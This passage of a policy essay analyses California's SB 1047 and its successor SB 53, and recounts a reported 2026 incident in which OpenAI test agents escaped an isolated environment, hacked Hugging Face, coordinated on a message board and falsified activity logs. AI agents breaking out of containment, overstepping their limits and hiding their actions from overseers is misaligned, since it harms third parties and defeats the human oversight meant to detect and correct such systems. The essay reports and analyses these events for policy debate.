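The section-by-section summary describes nearly the same test, which lawyers call "but-for" causation. Applied strictly, though, that test depends more on the attacker than on the ratio. Say a weapon costs $1 million to make without the model and $500,000 with it. A group with $2 million would have gone ahead either way, but a group with $700,000 could have done it only with the model's help. Gao's figures are therefore best treated as rules of thumb.

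Gao also wrote that harms from publicly accessible information didn't count, but the exclusion covered only information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. A commenter objected that the ordinary person of negligence law doesn't know very much, so a developer might be liable if its model explained material that any specialist could find in a library. The commenter compared two brilliant bioengineering teachers, a person who makes videos and an AI model, and said that if a student of either built a weapon, only the model's developer would face a lawsuit.

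Another commenter replied that the bill's test was what an ordinary person could get access to, not what that person already knew. Ordinary people could already use capable models below the threshold to find and explain nearly anything in print. A closer comparison than the videos would be a teacher who gave the future attacker private lessons, whom investigators would certainly want to question.

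The reply's reading fits the wording better, but the text leaves unclear whether a technical paper is "accessible" to someone who can download it but can't follow it. The reference to an ordinary person also made the exclusion narrower than it had been in June. Still, losing the exclusion would not by itself have made a developer liable. The state would also have had to show that the developer had violated the bill, usually by failing to take reasonable care, and that the harm depended on the model.

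### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who had criticised the bill in his newsletter since its introduction, thought the August changes left its main faults in place. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), he complained of "murky compliance standards", because developers had to take reasonable care over their models and other people's modifications of them before anyone had established what good practice was. He noted that users could trick nearly any existing model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, and that courts would decide which instructions were "precise" enough to count. This example is weaker than it looks, because there was no critical harm until a catastrophic attack followed the instructions.

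Ball's stronger argument was that juries might impose strict liability in practice, making developers pay for a catastrophe however careful they had been. He had understood Anthropic's proposal to mean that a company's protocol would largely decide whether it was liable, so a company with a plan as good as its competitors' would be fairly safe. In the final text the protocol was one consideration among several. The bill's wording doesn't support strict liability, and Mowshowitz replied that reasonable care was already the default standard in American law, and that the alternatives were a government checklist or strict liability itself. But a jury that has just heard about mass casualties may well find fault with almost any safety plan.

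Ball also wrote that the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name", because the new board would approve guidance that companies would feel bound to follow. That is partly right. The guidance was voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have had to explain why if it were taken to court.

Behind these disputes was a disagreement about what kind of product an AI model is. Ball asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Anthropic had used almost the same comparison in July to reach the opposite conclusion. It argued that a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using the laptop, whereas a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. The strength of that argument depends on whether the training holds up. It doesn't hold up for long once the weights are published, which makes the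 model more like the laptop, and the decision to publish then matters most. Ball accepted that if models did become that dangerous, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways of dealing with them, but he didn't think there was enough evidence that they would.

### What a violation would have cost

The largest fines were capped at a percentage of the cost, at market prices, of the computing used to train the model. Salaries and the cost of data didn't count. The cap was 10% for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model at the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing, that meant up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

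These fines applied only to violations from 2026 onwards that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill lists death, bodily harm, damage to property and theft as harms, with no minimum. It does not require a critical harm, although Mowshowitz's guide summarises the rule as if it did. A developer whose poor security let thieves take its model might have faced a fine even if nobody was hurt.

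The $10 million fine is small relative to a catastrophe, at 2% of the bill's $500 million damage threshold. The larger threat was that the attorney general could also seek damages for the harm itself, plus punitive damages. Victims kept any existing rights to sue under other laws. The bill also voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed liability under the bill on to customers.

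## What the bill would have changed, and what happened after the veto

Greenblatt ended his essay by listing the beliefs his support for the bill depended on. One was that the limited duty exemption would work smoothly for developers who tested harmless models reasonably well. The others were mostly about AI itself.

He thought that AI posed a substantial risk of catastrophe unless developers took precautions that might be costly. The risk came from future systems that could cheaply do mental work that only human professionals could do in 2024. He also needed at least one of these to be true:

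- Developers have a non-trivial chance of building seriously misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims they did not intend.
- Powerful AI gives attackers a catastrophic advantage over defenders, perhaps only because defenders are slow.
- AI is reasonably likely to make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years, and growth that fast carries some risk of catastrophe.
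- Without regulation like this, adversaries of the liberal democracies would gain power relative to them, for example by using AI to develop weapons.

The last condition was that the bill not make AI companies in democracies much less competitive, apart from the cost of safeguards that were justified anyway. Greenblatt saw no plausible way that it could hurt their competitiveness that much.

The four alternatives are easy to satisfy, because someone who thinks misalignment is unrealistic but worries about cyberattacks could still accept the list. The main disagreement is over the general claim of substantial risk, for which Ball, for one, thought the evidence was missing.

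Greenblatt worried most about AI systems acting on their own against human wishes. He worried less about people misusing a model that a company runs on its own servers, because he expected smaller incidents to come first, giving governments and companies a chance to respond before a massive one. His example was a botched bioweapon attack that kills its makers and twelve other people. He didn't expect massive risks, such as more than 10 million deaths, until AI could substantially speed up the economy and research.

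He did not explain why he thought even good enforcement would not ensure safety. One possible reason, based on Gao's account of reasonable care, is that a developer could take every precaution a reasonable person would and still lose control of a system that nobody knows how to control.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, before most of the organised opposition had formed. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill and the Senate agreed to the changes. Published counts of the August votes differ by one, with the Assembly vote given as 48–16 or 49–15 and the Senate vote as 30–9 or 29–9.

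The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources from its campaign, listed Elon Musk, his company xAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as supporters. It also counted Anthropic, although the company's August letter had stopped short of endorsing the bill. The opponents it listed were OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

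Some critics had called the bill a scheme by the largest AI companies to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten thought this was disproved by the fact that three of those companies opposed the bill. Their opposition is good evidence against the claim but not quite proof, since a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more. The blog also cited a poll, worded jointly by the bill's supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

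Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI could do.

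Astral Codex Ten replied that almost nobody had wanted the bill to cover small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that it would not, and supporters had given them. The blog also considered a more generous reading, that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of models. It argued that this works for a company that adapts a model for legal work, but not for a terrorist group that adapts one to build weapons, because the group won't comply with California's rules.

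Newsom's point about small models was technically sound, and Greenblatt had conceded much the same about his own FLOP threshold. But it was a poor reason for a veto, which left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards. The blog attributed the decision to wealthy investors close to Newsom, which is plausible, but the blog had supported the bill.

### Whether the campaign did any good

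People who feared an AI takeover later disagreed about whether the bill had been worth the effort. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, he argued that the bill's effect on public debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thought its backers had implied, by avoiding talk of extinction, that nobody could raise the subject and be taken seriously. In his view, they had also implied that annual safety reports would deal with the problem fairly well. He suspected that the fight had turned Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance against AI regulation and hardened opposition among Democrats such as Newsom and Pelosi.

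Soares would have preferred a bill openly aimed at the threat of extinction. He recalled thinking at the time that such a bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight. Another participant answered that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied for the veto would hardly have done so. That participant thought SB 1047 would have been good for the risk of AI takeover "on the merits", though it was far from everything AI regulation needed.

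Both could be right, because they were partly answering different questions. The participant was judging a law in force, while Soares was mainly judging a campaign that had failed. Later events count against Soares's claim about Newsom, who two years after the veto was asking for stronger powers than SB 1047 had contained. But Soares had also said that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it were influencing politicians at least as much as advances in capability were, and the events of 2026 fit that well.

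### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, and Wiener used its work for his next bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill would write into law safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Ball had suggested a similar approach just after the veto, which was to break SB 1047 into pieces and try audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, included whistleblower protection and transparency but not audits.

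The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, and they must not lie about the risks or about whether they follow the framework. Every three months, they must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

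| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
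| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No such requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if someone may be about to die or be injured |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Damages for the harm itself | Attorney general can seek them | Not provided for |

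According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply by publishing it, following it and being honest about it. This resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, except that Anthropic's proposal also included shared liability for catastrophes.

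SB 53 did not keep SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. In mid-2025, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require developers to disclose whether they could do so, and the committee stressed in its analysis that this differed from SB 1047's requirement. SB 53 also set lower fines. Even for the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, its cap for a first violation was ten times SB 53's maximum.

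The definition of a reportable incident soon mattered more than any of this. Under SB 1047, an incident would have been reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 generally requires actual harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that loses control of a model has to report it if somebody dies or is injured. Dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model is also reportable, but only outside an evaluation.

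### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their activity logs.

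Mission Local took these details from an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer when he wrote the essay. OpenAI had voluntarily given the investigators access, with limits. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI announced it.

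Eleven days later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes the company's proposal to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but not the attack OpenAI's agents also carried out on the company's own computers.

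### What SB 1047 would have added

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The hack matched two of the bill's examples of an incident, because controls had failed and a model had acted without being asked. The state would still have had to show that the hack increased the risk of a critical harm, but that shouldn't have been hard, since hundreds of agents had escaped and attacked another company's servers.

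It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its main testing duty would not have applied yet, because developers could run a model for evaluation before they had finished assessing it. Its security rules were mostly meant to stop outsiders from getting at a model, but in this case the model got out. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down, from before training. But someone has to notice a problem before they can shut a model down, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

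Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode AI, pointed to mandatory audits and an obligation to take further precautions against loss of control. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was weak, but the first annual audits were not due until 2026 and might not have been finished by July. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by "about two years". That seems a fair estimate of its main benefit. The state would have had reports, auditors and some practice in using them before the agents escaped, even if the bill's text did not fit this kind of escape very well.

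### California responds

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. CalMatters described it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether the law should require a kill switch, outside evaluators based inside AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety documents, and reports on a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

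The governor's office announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They go beyond SB 1047 in several ways:

- The state would set baseline safety standards. SB 1047's final text left the details to each developer's protocol.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under SB 1047 the attorney general would have needed a court order to compel one.
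- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input. SB 1047 had no such limit, although the acceleration of AI research was one of the five conditions in Greenblatt's proposed test for a dangerous model.

As of early December these were proposals, and most would need new legislation.

Two days before the announcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or interferes with a whole community. Bonta argued that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring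 the public that it had strict controls. He wanted a court to order changes to how the company worked and make it give up any profits from the practices he objected to.

OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in a statement that the suit seemed to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

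The suit shows that Bonta could seek an injunction and penalties even without SB 1047. But he had to apply laws written for other purposes to the testing of AI agents, and he complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted letters. SB 1047 would have given him a specific duty of care to enforce and a safety protocol to compare with the company's conduct.

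### Greenblatt's expectations against the record

Greenblatt's prediction that smaller incidents would come first was about misuse, where there is good reason to believe it. Many people might try to make a weapon with AI and most would be bad at it, so some would probably fail in public before anyone succeeded. Newsom's order mentions several apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and no resulting mass deaths. This fits the prediction but can't confirm it, because no massive attack has happened.

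The Hugging Face hack was closer to the danger that worried Greenblatt more, AI acting on its own, about which he had not offered the same reassurance. But the early incidents were small. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies, alleges that agents also tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

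Small failures are a less reliable warning when the AI can hide them. A failed bioweapon attack leaves visible casualties, but these agents falsified logs, and according to Newsom's order, some went undetected for months.

Greenblatt had expected governments and companies to respond to a misuse incident, and they did. OpenAI asked for a stronger law, and Newsom returned to ideas he had rejected. But four months after the hack became public, it had led to a lawsuit and a list of recommendations in California, and no new safety duty on developers. Newsom had signed a law in September to certify independent organisations that check AI models, but the state has until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. A response this slow is useful only if years pass between the small incidents and the massive ones.

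The record supports one of Greenblatt's four alternative conditions, that misalignment is non-trivially likely. OpenAI itself describes what its agents did as misalignment. Bonta rejected talk of rogue AI and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both explanations can be true, because a company that knows its agents may disobey has more reason to contain them. Neither explanation shows that misalignment will become bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

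Greenblatt was probably too optimistic about how often developers could have claimed exemptions. He had expected models like GPT-5 to lack hazardous capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Even if GPT-5 did lack hazardous capabilities, a developer in OpenAI's position would have struggled to claim an exemption, because it would have had to certify that it could reasonably exclude the danger.

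The weaker SB 53 so far supports Greenblatt's fear that enforcement would be too lax more than his fear that it would go too far. In the law's first year, its reporting rule did not apply to the most serious loss of control known at the time, and the chair of the responsible committee could not tell whether companies were obeying the rest of the law.
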